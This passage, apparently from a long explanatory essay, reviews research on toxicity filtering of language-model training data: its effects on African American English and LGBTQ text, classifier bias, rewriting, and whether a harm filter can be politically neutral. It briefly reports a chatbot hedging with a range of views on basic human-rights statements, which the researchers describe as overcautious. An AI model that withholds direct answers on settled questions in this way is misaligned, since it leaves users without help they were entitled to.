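AAE speakers also benefited from the filter. When human raters judged 100 of each model's continuations of AAE tweets, the average share of toxic ratings fell from 11% to 2%. For White-aligned tweets, it fell from 10% to 4%.

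Perspective's scores became less reliable as the models improved. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the strictest model's continuations that scored above 0.5. Human raters judged most high-scoring text from the heavily detoxified models harmless. A developer who kept tightening the filter to lower the scores would partly be training the model not to mention gay people.

### Recognising abuse

Filtering also leaves a model with fewer examples of abuse to learn from. Welbl's team built a toxicity classifier on top of each model's internal representations, and its F1 score fell from 0.78 to 0.73 under the strictest filter. F1 penalizes both missed abuse and wrong flags, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

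Longpre and colleagues ran a larger set of experiments in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, with 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters. For some of these, they took a version of C4 made without the word list and filtered it with Perspective at five thresholds. They also tried an inverse filter, which deletes the least toxic text. The table shows how each filter changed the models' average score on question-answering tests unrelated to toxicity.

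| Text deleted | Data kept | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Scores above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Scores above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| Scores below 0.06 (inverse filter) | 92% | +1.7% |

Some of the decline may come from having less text. But the inverse filter also removed text, and scores went up, so the kind of text matters as well as the amount. Thresholds don't carry over from one study to another. A threshold of 0.5 removed 24% of the data here, but only 0.6% of documents scored that high in Welbl's copy of C4, which the word list had already filtered.

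Models trained on the most heavily filtered text were the worst at identifying toxic text, even after further training on labelled examples. The inverse filter produced the best results on every test set for this task. A developer who filters a corpus to protect minorities may therefore produce a model that is worse at detecting abuse of them.

Deleting a whole source involves the same trade-off. When Longpre and colleagues left books out of The Pile, the model produced 6.2% less toxic text but became 1.3% worse at identifying it. Quality filters, by contrast, improved recognition of toxic text by about 2% but also made the models produce more of it.

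### Training on one side's text

A filter that deleted more text from one political side would leave a corpus that leans towards the other. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, tested an extreme form of this by further training two 2019 models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on text that was all left-leaning, all centrist or all right-leaning, each from news sites and from Reddit. They first removed potentially hateful text with a classifier, so the effects came from text that had passed a harm filter.

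Training on left- or right-leaning text generally moved the models' answers to the Political Compass test in that direction. The clearest shift was in RoBERTa, which went from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social axis (−10 is liberal, 10 is conservative) after training on left-leaning Reddit forums. Most shifts were much smaller. Because the researchers changed the training text themselves, these results are better evidence of cause and effect than the correlation between corpora and models' opinions described in the previous section.

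The team then trained four of the RoBERTa versions to detect hate speech. The table shows each version's score out of 100 on hate speech against six of the ten groups tested.

| Target of the hate speech | Left news | Left Reddit | Right news | Right Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| Muslims | 90.0 | 89.9 | 88.7 | 89.3 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
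| Christians | 87.8 | 87.7 | 89.6 | 87.7 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |
| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |

Both left-trained versions detected hate against Black people, Muslims and LGBTQ+ people better than both right-trained ones. Feng and colleagues conclude that right-trained models tend to be better at detecting hate against dominant groups, but their evidence is mixed. The version trained on right-leaning Reddit posts was the worst of the four at detecting hate against men and no better than the left-trained ones at detecting hate against Christians. Most of the gaps are only a point or two, and overall scores varied by several tenths of a point between runs.

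These gaps matter for web corpora because many toxicity classifiers are built on language models. If a developer used one of these versions to filter the next corpus, the filter would let through more abuse of some groups than of others.

As a remedy, the team combined the predictions of models with different political leanings. On one hate speech dataset, the combination reached 90.2% accuracy, averaged over hateful and harmless text, compared with 88.8% for the best single partisan model. Combining classifiers often improves accuracy whatever their politics, so political variety may not have caused the improvement.

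### Adding toxic text on purpose

These experiments mostly test models straight after pretraining, but the public almost always uses models that have had further training. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied both stages. They trained models with about a billion parameters on roughly 20 billion tokens of C4, and added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, in amounts from 0% to 25%. They then applied several common corrections. The table gives Perspective's toxicity scores, from 0 to 100, for the models' output on one set of prompts.

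| Correction after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example conversations | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

The model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the other model before correction, but less toxic after every kind of correction. One correction was steering, which shifts the model's internal activations away from toxicity while it writes. Strong steering harmed the 4chan model's general language ability more, with a loss of 3.23 compared with 2.88 for the other model. Under weak steering the losses were almost equal (2.65 and 2.63), so the weak-steering result is better evidence of a real advantage. The benefit was greatest at around 10% 4chan data and shrank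 when the team added more.

Li and colleagues explain the result by the way models store concepts. Each concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the model's internal space, and a model with more concepts than dimensions has to let some directions overlap. If vᵢ is the direction for concept i, with length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other concept:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j other than i

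An entanglement score of 0 means a developer could suppress the concept without affecting any other, while a score near 1 means suppressing it would also suppress something unrelated. In a toy model with 12 features and only four dimensions, rare features were the most entangled, and they became less so as the researchers added examples of them. The evidence from the real models was less direct. Simple classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate on average at telling toxic text from harmless text when they used activations from the model trained with the most 4chan text.

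The 4chan posts came from a board called "Politically Incorrect", so adding them to the training data brings in a particular kind of politics as well as abuse. The team tested the models' toxicity, general ability and resistance to attacks, but not their political opinions. Adding 4chan posts is also a poor test of restoring the pages that the C4 word list deleted, because those included a lot of legal, medical and scientific text.

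### Tighter controls and larger models

The best-controlled recent experiment supports deletion in one respect. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, trained small BERT-like models on a corpus of about 100 million words in which classifiers had labelled 3.4% of the sentences toxic or hateful. They deleted those sentences in one altered version of the corpus, had Llama-3.3-70B rewrite them in a second, and deleted an equal number of non-toxic sentences in a third.

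The bias test used pairs of sentences, one of which fits a stereotype. An unbiased model should prefer the stereotypical sentence half the time. Deleting the toxic sentences reduced bias substantially and language ability slightly. Deleting non-toxic sentences reduced language ability by the same amount but reduced bias less, so the reduction in bias can't come only from having less text. Rewriting the toxic sentences improved language ability slightly but reduced bias surprisingly little, possibly because the rewriting model introduced its own biases.

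Trhlik and colleagues recommend such small models for exploring ideas but say researchers still need to confirm promising methods on larger ones. Their stereotype tests also don't measure how well a model handles AAE or harmless text about minorities, where the earlier studies found the damage.

All the pretraining experiments described here used models with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer, and nobody appears to have published the same comparisons of dialects and identity groups for a much larger model. The findings about minorities are therefore well supported for small models from around 2021 but unconfirmed for current ones.

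Research on other kinds of filtering gives some idea of what might change with size. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that when the supply of text is limited, it can be best to train language models without a filter. This finding concerns how well models learn from text of mixed quality, not whether they become abusive or treat groups differently.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge rather than toxic text. Deleting whole documents made it harder to train a model afterwards to respond properly to medical questions, but filtering individual tokens did not. Token filtering could also let a toxicity filter keep the rest of a page, but it may not work as well on toxicity. As Rathi and Radford point out, a model filtered for toxicity has still seen the words that toxic text uses, but not in a toxic context.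 Removing single words would also miss politely worded hostility, and a clinic's page on safer sex would make little sense without the word "sex".

### Leaving text in and correcting the model later

For Llama 2, released in 2023, Meta chose not to filter toxic text out of the pretraining data. One stated reason was to avoid accidental "demographic erasure", the loss of text by or about some groups. The company relied on later training to make the chat version safe.

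The 4chan experiment supports the idea that a model can be easier to correct if it has seen abuse. But the GPT-2 experiment shows that correction can do the same harm as filtering. None of its correction methods changed the original corpus, and the altered models still handled African American English (AAE) worse. Keeping a group's text in the corpus helps that group only if the people who correct the model don't treat the group's language as toxic.

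The people who write and rate the examples for later training make the political choice instead. In Olmo 3, those examples leaned further left than the web text. A developer can redo this stage without repeating pretraining, so a mistake here is easier to fix than text missing from the corpus.

Another option is to keep toxic text but label it. Li and colleagues tested a method that adds a Perspective score to each text during pretraining. To get polite output, the user starts the prompt with a toxicity score of 0. On the prompts used in the table above, this lowered toxicity from 41.4 to 22.0, but on a second set it made little difference (31.2 to 28.3). *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google used Perspective to label part of the training data for PaLM 2 in a similar way. If the classifier wrongly gives harmless text about gay people a high score,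 the model still learns from that text, but it also learns to avoid producing such text whenever a user asks for polite output.

### Choosing sources with communities

Developers can also involve the people whose language they want to include. In BigScience, the international collaboration that built the multilingual model BLOOM, speakers of the languages helped choose sources. This way, people who know a community's text make the first decision about it, instead of a list or classifier made for another purpose.

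BLOOM's developers still used filters. Arnett and colleagues describe how they removed texts with a high proportion of words associated with pornographic spam. A rule based on proportion is much less likely to remove long pages than C4's rule. One listed word in a 10,000-word court judgment is 0.01% of the text, which is below any sensible limit. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* estimates that web pages still made up about 60% of BLOOM's data.

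BLOOM differs from other models in too many ways for us to tell from its behaviour what community selection contributed. The method also doesn't specify who speaks for a community. Even the three speakers of African American English in the study by Deas and colleagues disagreed about which texts were stereotypical, so choosing different people could produce a different corpus.

### Checking a classifier across dialects

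The Dolma team kept automatic filtering but checked its classifiers on different varieties of English. In such a check, a developer runs the classifier on harmless text in each variety and compares the false positive rates at the threshold the filter will use. If the rates differ, the developer can retrain the classifier, raise the threshold or drop the filter.

A good result applies only to the dialects and kinds of text that were checked. In the later test by Deas and colleagues, for example, Dolma's toxicity classifier still scored documents labelled AAE worse than White-aligned ones. The developer has to decide which dialects to check, what text should represent them and how large a gap is acceptable. A classifier that treats dialects equally may still treat some political opinions worse than others.

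### Treating text by severity

Most filters either keep a text or delete it. Arnett and colleagues designed a system with more options for filtering Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain text, mostly old books and newspapers. They tried an existing toxicity classifier trained on modern web text and found that it tended to give higher scores to texts with many capital letters and seemed too sensitive to words such as "fear" and "army". A word list would also do badly, because in one collection of historical newspapers, every use of "bitch" they found referred to a dog or other animal.

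The Celadon classifier gives each text five scores from 0 to 3, one for violence and one each for bias about race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and disability. A text that objectively mentions a stereotype gets 0. Implied bias gets 1, openly expressed bias 2, and active promotion of hatred 3. The plan is to keep mildly toxic texts with a content warning and to rewrite the worst ones before returning them to the corpus.

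The team published both the Celadon classifier and its training data, so outsiders can check its judgements, which they can't do with Perspective. But the classifier is based on very few human judgements. The annotators agreed on scores for a handful of texts and used them to choose a language model and refine its instructions. That model, Llama 3.1, then labelled two million samples, of which about 640,000 were used to train Celadon. Among the other models the team tried, Claude 3 Haiku often gave the highest score to texts that people scored lower, and GPT-3.5 tended to score too low. The same written scale would therefore have produced a stricter filter with Claude 3 Haiku and a more lenient one with GPT-3.5.

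Applying the scale also requires political judgements. Bias about origin includes bias against immigrants and refugees, so a labeller has to decide whether an old editorial calling for less immigration is an argument or an expression of bias. An editorial with a score of 1 would stay, with a warning, under the plan for Common Corpus, but would count as toxic under the Apertus team's rule, which covers any score above zero.

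### Rewriting toxic text

A developer who rewrites a text tries to keep its meaning and change only its wording. In *Generative Data Refinement*, Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 to rewrite 100,000 pairs of messages from the same 4chan board that Li's team used. The average Perspective score fell from 0.19 to 0.13, slightly below the 0.14 for conversations that Gemini wrote from scratch.

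To see whether useful content survived, the researchers also had Gemini turn facts in the original messages into quiz questions. After further training on the rewritten messages, a small Gemini model correctly answered 92% of a sample of 5,000 questions, more than it had before that training. The rewritten messages were also about as varied as the originals. The main drawback is the computing required, which Jiang and colleagues put at up to a third of that needed for a full training run on the same text, though using smaller models could reduce it.

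Other researchers have tried rewriting only the toxic parts of a text. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes a method that has a language model find and replace them. With GPT2-XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, the method cut the probability of toxic output from 0.42 to 0.18.

Toxicity scores and factual quizzes don't measure whether a political opinion survives rewriting. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, by Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz, lets readers check a few cases by printing original tweets beside a language model's rewrites. One tweet, which Perspective scored 0.91 for toxicity, called the prophet Muhammad a paedophile, rapist and murderer. The rewrite says that Muhammad "has been described in various ways, including controversial ones".

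The original tweet contains three accusations, which many readers would find hateful and some critics of Islam would defend. The new version replaces them with a statement that people disagree about Muhammad, without mentioning what they disagree about. A model trained on it would learn neither the accusations nor that the writer believed them, even though a count of documents in the corpus would still include the tweet.

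Rewriting can also remove abusive language but leave the hostility. Another tweet in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* sarcastically thanked the Auschwitz museum for its hospitality to Jews, then cursed them. The rewritten version keeps the thanks and a hashtag praising Hitler, but replaces the curse with a remark about having strong feelings. This version would be harder for a toxicity classifier to catch, and a model could learn the antisemitic joke from it without the swearing that marks it as abuse.

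The earlier finding that rewriting shifts the debate less than deletion is based on millions of tweets taken together, so it can hold even when rewriting removes individual claims. A developer could check for political changes by asking readers from both parties to compare a sample of originals and rewrites, without seeing the toxicity scores, and judge whether each writer would still recognise the opinion as their own.

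## Whether a harm filter can be politically neutral

Deleting, labelling and rewriting text all require somebody to decide what counts as harmful. Whether they can do this without taking a political side depends partly on what "neutral" means. People who argue about filters use the word in several senses, and a filter that is neutral in one sense is often not neutral in another.

### Two sides and one filter

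Suppose that two political sides, A and B, have each written 1,000 documents in a corpus, and everyone agrees that 50 of A's and 100 of B's are harmful. A filter deletes 80% of each side's harmful documents and 2% of its harmless ones. It therefore deletes 59 of A's documents (40 harmful and 19 harmless) and 98 of B's (80 harmful and 18 harmless).

The table lists six possible meanings of neutrality and applies each to this filter and to a perfect one, which deletes every harmful document and nothing else.

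| Meaning of neutrality | The 80% filter | A perfect filter |
|---|---|---|
| One rule for all text | Yes | Yes |
| Equal removal rates | No: 5.9% of A's documents, 9.8% of B's | No: 5% and 10% |
| Equal error rates | Yes: 20% of harmful text missed and 2% of harmless text deleted on each side | Yes: no errors |
| Equal accuracy among removed texts | No: 68% of A's were harmful, 82% of B's | Yes: 100% for both |
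| Unchanged political composition | No: B's share of the corpus falls from 50% to 48.9% | No: it falls to 48.6% |
| A definition of harm that both sides accept | Yes, by assumption | Yes, by assumption |

A's supporters can correctly complain that almost a third of the documents removed from their side were harmless, compared with less than a fifth for B, while B's supporters can correctly complain that they lost 98 documents and A only 59. A filter that made no mistakes would settle A's complaint but strengthen B's, because it would delete twice as much from B as from A. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* reaches the same conclusion about social media. Even if everybody accepted one measure of hate speech, moderation would change the mix of content unless toxicity had nothing to do with what people were discussing.

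To equalize removal rates, a developer starting from the perfect filter would have to treat the two sides differently, either by deleting 50 harmless documents from A or by keeping 50 harmful ones from B. The Apertus team's 5% quota involves a similar tradeoff between languages.

Applying the same rule to every page does not by itself make a filter politically neutral. For example, a filter that deleted every page containing the word "Republican" would apply the same rule to all pages.

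### Why the measures conflict

A similar dispute arose over COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the company that makes it, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both could be right, using an equation that holds for any yes-or-no test:

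FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose two political sides have different shares of harmful documents, and a harm filter's deletions are correct equally often for both. The filter then can't both delete the same share of each side's harmless documents and miss the same share of each side's harmful ones, unless it never deletes a harmless document. The same constraint applies to the COMPAS data, in which 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If high-risk ratings were equally accurate for both groups, the error rates had to differ.

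Suppose the developer in the example adjusts the filter so that 80% of the documents it deletes from each side are harmful, while it still catches 80% of the harmful ones. By the formula, it now deletes 10 of A's harmless documents (1.1%) and 20 of B's (2.2%). This resolves A's complaint about accuracy, but a harmless document from B is now twice as likely to be deleted as one from A.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about three conditions on scores. First, scores should be calibrated on each side, so that 30% of each side's texts with a score of 0.3 are harmful. Second, harmless texts should have the same average score on both sides. Third, harmful texts should also have the same average score on both sides.

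A short calculation shows why the conditions clash. Call the average score of harmless texts x and that of harmful texts y. If the scores are calibrated, a side's average score over all its texts must equal its share of harmful text, p:

(1 − p)x + py = p, which gives x = (1 − y) × p/(1 − p)

The value of p/(1 − p) is 1/19 for A and 1/9 for B. The same x and y can satisfy both equations only if y is 1 and x is 0, which means the scores are perfect. Otherwise, all three conditions can be met only if both sides have the same share of harmful text. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that nearly meeting all three requires nearly perfect scores or nearly equal shares. The result applies to human moderators as well as software.

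These proofs show that a conflict exists, but its size depends on the corpus. In the example, the accuracy of removals differs by 14 percentage points between the sides. B's share of the corpus still falls by only about one point, because harmful text is rare on both sides. The 2024 election posts suggest that the shift would be larger for a subject like immigration.

A developer can't use mathematics to decide which measure of fairness to choose, and Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept. Equal false positive rates seem to best address the complaint that filters suppress one side's speech. With equal rates, a filter is as likely to remove a harmless page whatever its author's politics, and the developer doesn't have to keep abusive pages for the sake of balance.

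### Neutral aims, treatment and effects

Political philosophers have similarly debated whether a state can be neutral between ways of life. In *Liberal Neutrality*, Patten distinguishes neutrality in a policy's aims, in how it treats people's ways of life, and in its effects on them.

A neutral aim is too easy to claim to show that a filter is neutral. A government might make one religion official only to strengthen public trust in the state, without judging whether the religion is true or aiming to favour its believers. Most people would still call the policy biased. The C4 team likewise meant to avoid imposing its own views, but its word list removed African American English (AAE) at a far higher rate than White-aligned English.

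Neutral effects are too hard to achieve. Patten points out that even basic freedoms have unequal effects, since unpopular ways of life have fewer followers when people can leave them. Requiring a filter to leave the political composition of a corpus unchanged would similarly rule out the perfect filter in the example, which deletes only text that both sides consider harmful.

Patten prefers neutral treatment. For example, a town that opens a public field to any team sport treats softball and cricket equally because it gives them the same access, even if many residents want to play softball and too few like cricket to make up a match. A harm filter would be neutral in this sense if it treated equally abusive texts the same way, whichever side they came from or attacked. Researchers test for this by swapping the names of groups.

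The weak point of this standard is the phrase "equally abusive". Patten accepts that neutral treatment requires a way to measure what each side receives without looking at the results. Insults are harder to compare this way than money or access to a field. A swap test relies on the assumption that calling Republicans selfish is as harmful as calling disabled people selfish, which many people would reject.

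### When the sides disagree about harm

Disagreement about who is vulnerable to harm follows political lines. The University at Buffalo (2026) describes 12 studies of this question, with more than 6,000 participants in total. Liberals tended to divide people into groups that are very vulnerable and groups that are not, while conservatives tended to think that everyone faces a similar risk of harm, regardless of group.

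If conservatives see all groups as equally vulnerable to harm and liberals see some groups as more vulnerable than others, neither obvious rule for a hate filter is neutral. Protecting every group equally fits the conservative view, and protecting some groups more fits the liberal one. Rozado's ranking of groups is therefore evidence of unequal treatment only to people who think the same insult does equal harm to every group. The gap he found between Democrats and Republicans is harder to defend by appealing to vulnerability, since few people think one party's voters are much more vulnerable than the other's.

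Disagreement about harm also undermines the measures in the table. With COMPAS, researchers could later check who had reoffended, but no later event shows whether a text was harmful. Someone has to judge whether the texts are harmful before anyone can calculate a filter's error rate.

Suppose the earlier counts of harmful documents, 50 from side A and 100 from side B, reflect only A's view. Of B's 100, 60 argue politely that immigrants are ruining the country, which B regards as ordinary politics. B agrees that A's 50 are harmful but objects to another 30 of A's documents, which call B's supporters bigots. By B's definition, then, A wrote 80 harmful documents and B wrote 40.

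A filter that perfectly applies A's definition of harm deletes 50 documents from A and 100 from B, while one that perfectly applies B's definition deletes 80 from A and 40 from B. By B's definition, A's filter wrongly deletes 60 of B's 960 harmless documents and none of A's. Each side could publish an honest audit showing that its own filter is fair and the other side's is biased.

A developer filtering hateful text from a web corpus must decide whether to delete text that denies that transgender women are women. Deleting it as hateful relies on the view that denying a person's gender demeans that person. Keeping it as legitimate opinion relies on the view that the statement is about sex and attacks nobody, or that open debate matters more than any insult it contains. Supporters and opponents of transgender rights disagree on these points.

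The Oversight Board's *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025) shows how such a dispute can divide people applying the same rules. The board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, considered two video posts. One shows somebody confronting a transgender woman for using a women's bathroom, and the other shows a transgender athlete winning a race. A majority of the board agreed with Meta's decision to leave both posts up.

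PinkNews' *Anti-trans posts can stay, Meta board rules* (2025) reports that a majority of the board found no direct attack on people because of their gender identity in the two posts. A minority thought both posts would have broken the version of the policy Meta used before January 2025. The 19th (2025) reports that the board treated the posts as part of a public debate in which people may express offensive views. GLAAD, an LGBTQ advocacy group, objected that the posts misgender identifiable people and break Meta's rule against bullying and harassment.

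The 19th reports that the board asked Meta to remove the word "transgenderism" from its hate policy to frame the rules neutrally. Many transgender people reject the word because it suggests that being transgender is an ideology.

The case for keeping contested text is stronger in a training corpus than on a platform. Leaving a post on Instagram exposes the person in the video to more abuse, but adding its text to a corpus does not show it to anyone. The text could cause harm later if a model repeats the claim as fact or uses it to insult someone. But a model that has never seen the claim can't explain the dispute to a user, so the developer still has to weigh one harm against the other.

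A developer can keep disputed text without agreeing with it, just as a library doesn't endorse every book on its shelves. But the reason for keeping it is still a value that some people rank lower than others do. Patten calls this being neutral for non-neutral reasons, as when a constitution protects all opinions equally because its writers believe that free debate reveals the truth. The developer would also have to apply the policy to both sides, for example by keeping texts that call opponents of transgender rights bigots.

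### Neutral rules with unequal results

The 80% filter in the first example shows how a filter with equal error rates can remove more from one side. Mosleh and colleagues similarly argue, in discussing Twitter's suspensions of Trump supporters, that a platform that enforces a rule against misinformation fairly will suspend more people from whichever group shares more of it. David Rand, one of the researchers, said the basic point would be the same if liberals had shared more misinformation and Twitter had suspended more of them.

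This objection is sound against anyone who treats unequal removal rates as proof of bias, although such rates don't prove that a filter is fair. It applies equally to left-wing and right-wing complaints. A high removal rate for documents in African American English doesn't prove bias by itself, so critics of the C4 list need the further evidence that it deleted harmless text and reclaimed words.

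However, the argument depends on a fair way to decide who broke the rule. Mosleh and colleagues could use politically balanced panels to rate news sites. Harm filters have no equivalent, since raters from different parties hardly agreed about which comments on guns were offensive. In the second version of the example, B writes twice as much harmful text as A by one definition and half as much by the other, so a developer who says that B breaks the rule more often has already chosen a definition.

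### How moderation can change what people write

A rule could also treat every existing text fairly and still affect which texts people write next. *Spiral of Silence* (Bao and Liu, 2025) mathematically models a social network with a political majority and minority. Each user is either civil or toxic by temperament and can write one post. The platform deletes some or all of the toxic posts but no civil ones. With fewer posts competing for attention, each surviving post reaches more readers.

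Readers in the model dislike both toxic posts and posts from the other side. Suppose they weigh the two equally. At the model's settings, a reader from the writer's own side then has a 50% chance of liking a civil post and a 25% chance of disliking it. These chances are reversed for a reader from the other side. If a dislike hurts the writer as much as a like pleases them, each reader from the writer's side is worth +0.25 on average and each reader from the other side −0.25.

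On a network split 60 to 40, the average reader is therefore worth +0.05 to a majority writer (0.6 × 0.25 − 0.4 × 0.25) and −0.05 to a minority writer. Deleting toxic posts brings both writers more readers, so civil members of the majority write more and civil members of the minority write less. This happens even if both sides have the same number of toxic users.

Moderation's effect on civil writers depends on how hostile the two sides are to each other. Let α be the weight, from 0 to 1, that readers give to politics, and let s be the other side's share of the readers. If a dislike hurts a writer as much as a like pleases them, moderation encourages a side's civil writers when α is below 1/(4s) and discourages them when α is above it. With a 60–40 split, the limits are about 0.42 for the minority and 0.63 for the majority. Civil writers on both sides therefore write more when α is below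 both limits and less when it is above both.

Bao and Liu did not measure these weights on a real platform, so their model shows that the effect is possible but not how common it is. They cite a 2022 study in which about 22% of creators held back posts about themselves or their beliefs to avoid negative reactions. That fits the model's assumption about dislikes, but it doesn't test whether moderation made the creators more reluctant. Personalised feeds could weaken the effect by showing posts mostly to readers who agree with them, although Bao and Liu found that this can shrink the minority's audience and encourage its toxic members.

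The mechanism matters only indirectly for web corpora. A corpus filter deletes copies of pages that people have already written. It doesn't bring extra readers to the pages it keeps, and their authors probably never learn about it. But some text in a crawl comes from moderated forums, and if moderation silenced a minority there, the missing posts never reached the filter. That minority could be conservatives on one site and liberals on another.

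### Whether leaving everything in is neutral

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that inaction can't be neutral, because it favours whichever side is already stronger. In a corpus not filtered for harm, that would be the side that has written more text or that the crawler has visited more often. The finished corpora that Ceron and colleagues examined all contained more left-leaning than right-leaning documents, so there is little reason to expect the raw web to be balanced.

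*The Content Moderator's Dilemma* cites research suggesting that toxic language discourages people from joining online discussions and disproportionately silences minorities. If so, even an unfiltered crawl lacks some of what the targets of abuse would have written.

Training without a filter also has unequal effects. Suppose A's 50 harmful documents attack B's supporters, and B's 100 harmful documents attack A's supporters. A developer who keeps them all trains the model on twice as many documents that attack A's supporters as documents that attack B's.

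The best reply is that failing to correct an imbalance isn't the same as causing one. The town that opened its field to every sport did not wrong the cricket players by declining to find them more teammates. By Patten's standard, a developer who keeps everything treats all opinions alike and doesn't have to judge any of them. That is an advantage over a filter built on a disputed definition of harm, but only in how opinions are treated, so it gives people who object to the effects no reason to be satisfied. The dispute about harm also comes up again in later training.

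### Whether neutrality can be approximated

Fisher and colleagues give several other reasons why full neutrality is impossible. The moderate midpoint between left and right is itself a political position. Neutrality also rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everyone shares. Nobody can fully verify neutrality, because the consequences of a decision are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden.

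They still think neutrality is worth pursuing because it can be a matter of degree, an idea they take from the philosopher Joseph Raz. They propose eight techniques for approximating it in chatbots and other AI systems. The table adapts five of them to corpus filters, which their paper does not discuss.

| Technique for AI systems | Rough equivalent for a corpus filter | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
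| Refuse political questions | Delete all political text | The model learns little about politics |
| Present all reasonable views | Keep reasonable text from every side | Someone must decide which views are reasonable |
| Treat similar requests alike | Give the same verdict when the groups in a text are swapped | Assumes that attacks on all groups do equal harm |
| Disclose the system's leanings | Publish the filter and its removal rates for each side | Reveals a political effect without removing it |
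| Encourage many systems with different leanings | Have developers use different filters | Users must know how the filters differ |

Disclosure is the easiest of these, because a developer can publish removal rates without first deciding what counts as harm. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that breaks down a system's leanings by issue and lists their likely sources, including training data. For a harm filter, such a label could give removal and false positive rates for each side, with readers from each party separately judging which removals were false positives.

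Approximating neutrality is difficult when different measures rank the same filters differently. In the first example, replacing the 80% filter with the perfect one balances the accuracy of removals but moves the political composition further from the original. A developer who wants to be "more neutral" has to say which measure should improve and accept that another may get worse.

Approximating neutrality also requires deciding which questions are open to dispute. When Fisher and colleagues tested chatbots, they included 48 statements based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and decided that the right response was a direct answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, instead gave a range of views in 68.8% of cases, and the researchers described it as the most cautious model they tested. Deciding that basic rights don't need a balanced debate is a political choice, though most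 readers would probably agree with it. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge this when they call their preferred responses subjective.

They also concede that narrower forms of neutrality may be possible for people who accept the values behind them. A filter could, for instance, be neutral between parties that both accept tolerance and free debate, without trying to be neutral towards people who reject those values. Patten similarly argues that a state owes no neutrality to ways of life that would deny others a fair chance to pursue their own. By this reasoning, a developer would be justified in deleting calls to strip a group of its rights, but would still have to decide whether a bill about school sports or a sermon on marriage amounts to such a call.

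### Definitions that both sides accept

Another way to reduce the dispute is to delete only what the law prohibits, so that legislators and courts, rather than the developer, define what counts as harmful. But a web crawl covers most countries, and their laws differ. Germany bans Holocaust denial, for example, while the United States protects it as free speech. Filtering by American law would leave in most of the slurs and insults that harm filters are supposed to remove, and if developers followed the strictest law anywhere, one government would decide what models trained for people in other countries can learn.

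A developer could instead delete only text that people on both sides consider harmful. This may be more practical than it appears from the public argument. In *Illusory interparty disagreement*, Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024) ran a survey experiment on which hate speech Americans want social media platforms to remove. Democrats and Republicans largely agreed, although each party wrongly believed that the other disagreed.

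That finding seems to conflict with the near-zero agreement between parties over comments on guns, but the two studies asked different questions. Solomon and colleagues asked about removing hate speech, while raters in the gun study judged whether comments from ordinary political arguments were offensive. The parties may agree fairly well about attacks on ethnic and religious groups but little about rude arguments over policy. If so, a cross-party definition would work best for the text that hate filters were originally meant to catch.

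People who agree that a text is bad can still disagree about removing it. Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, showed people false headlines. Even when Republicans accepted that a headline was false, they were half as likely as Democrats to say that platforms should remove it and more than twice as likely to call removal censorship. The same gap may not exist for hate speech, but the study suggests that developers should ask people what should be deleted as well as what they find harmful.

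A rule that requires agreement also favors the side that wants to delete less. If A wants to delete 60 documents, B wants to delete 50, and 40 are on both lists, the filter deletes only those 40. The corpus then keeps 20 documents that A considers harmful and 10 that B does. The rule can affect each side's own writing unequally too, as Renault and colleagues found for Community Notes on X.

Finally, two parties can agree at the expense of people who have little influence in either. Since most raters in both parties took offence at swearing, a cross-party filter might delete many rap lyrics without favouring either party. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* warns that broad public agreement has often suppressed the opinions of minorities. A developer could also give AAE speakers, LGBTQ people or religious minorities a veto over deletions. But each new veto can only reduce what the filter deletes,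 and some of the text it then keeps may be abuse of those same minorities.
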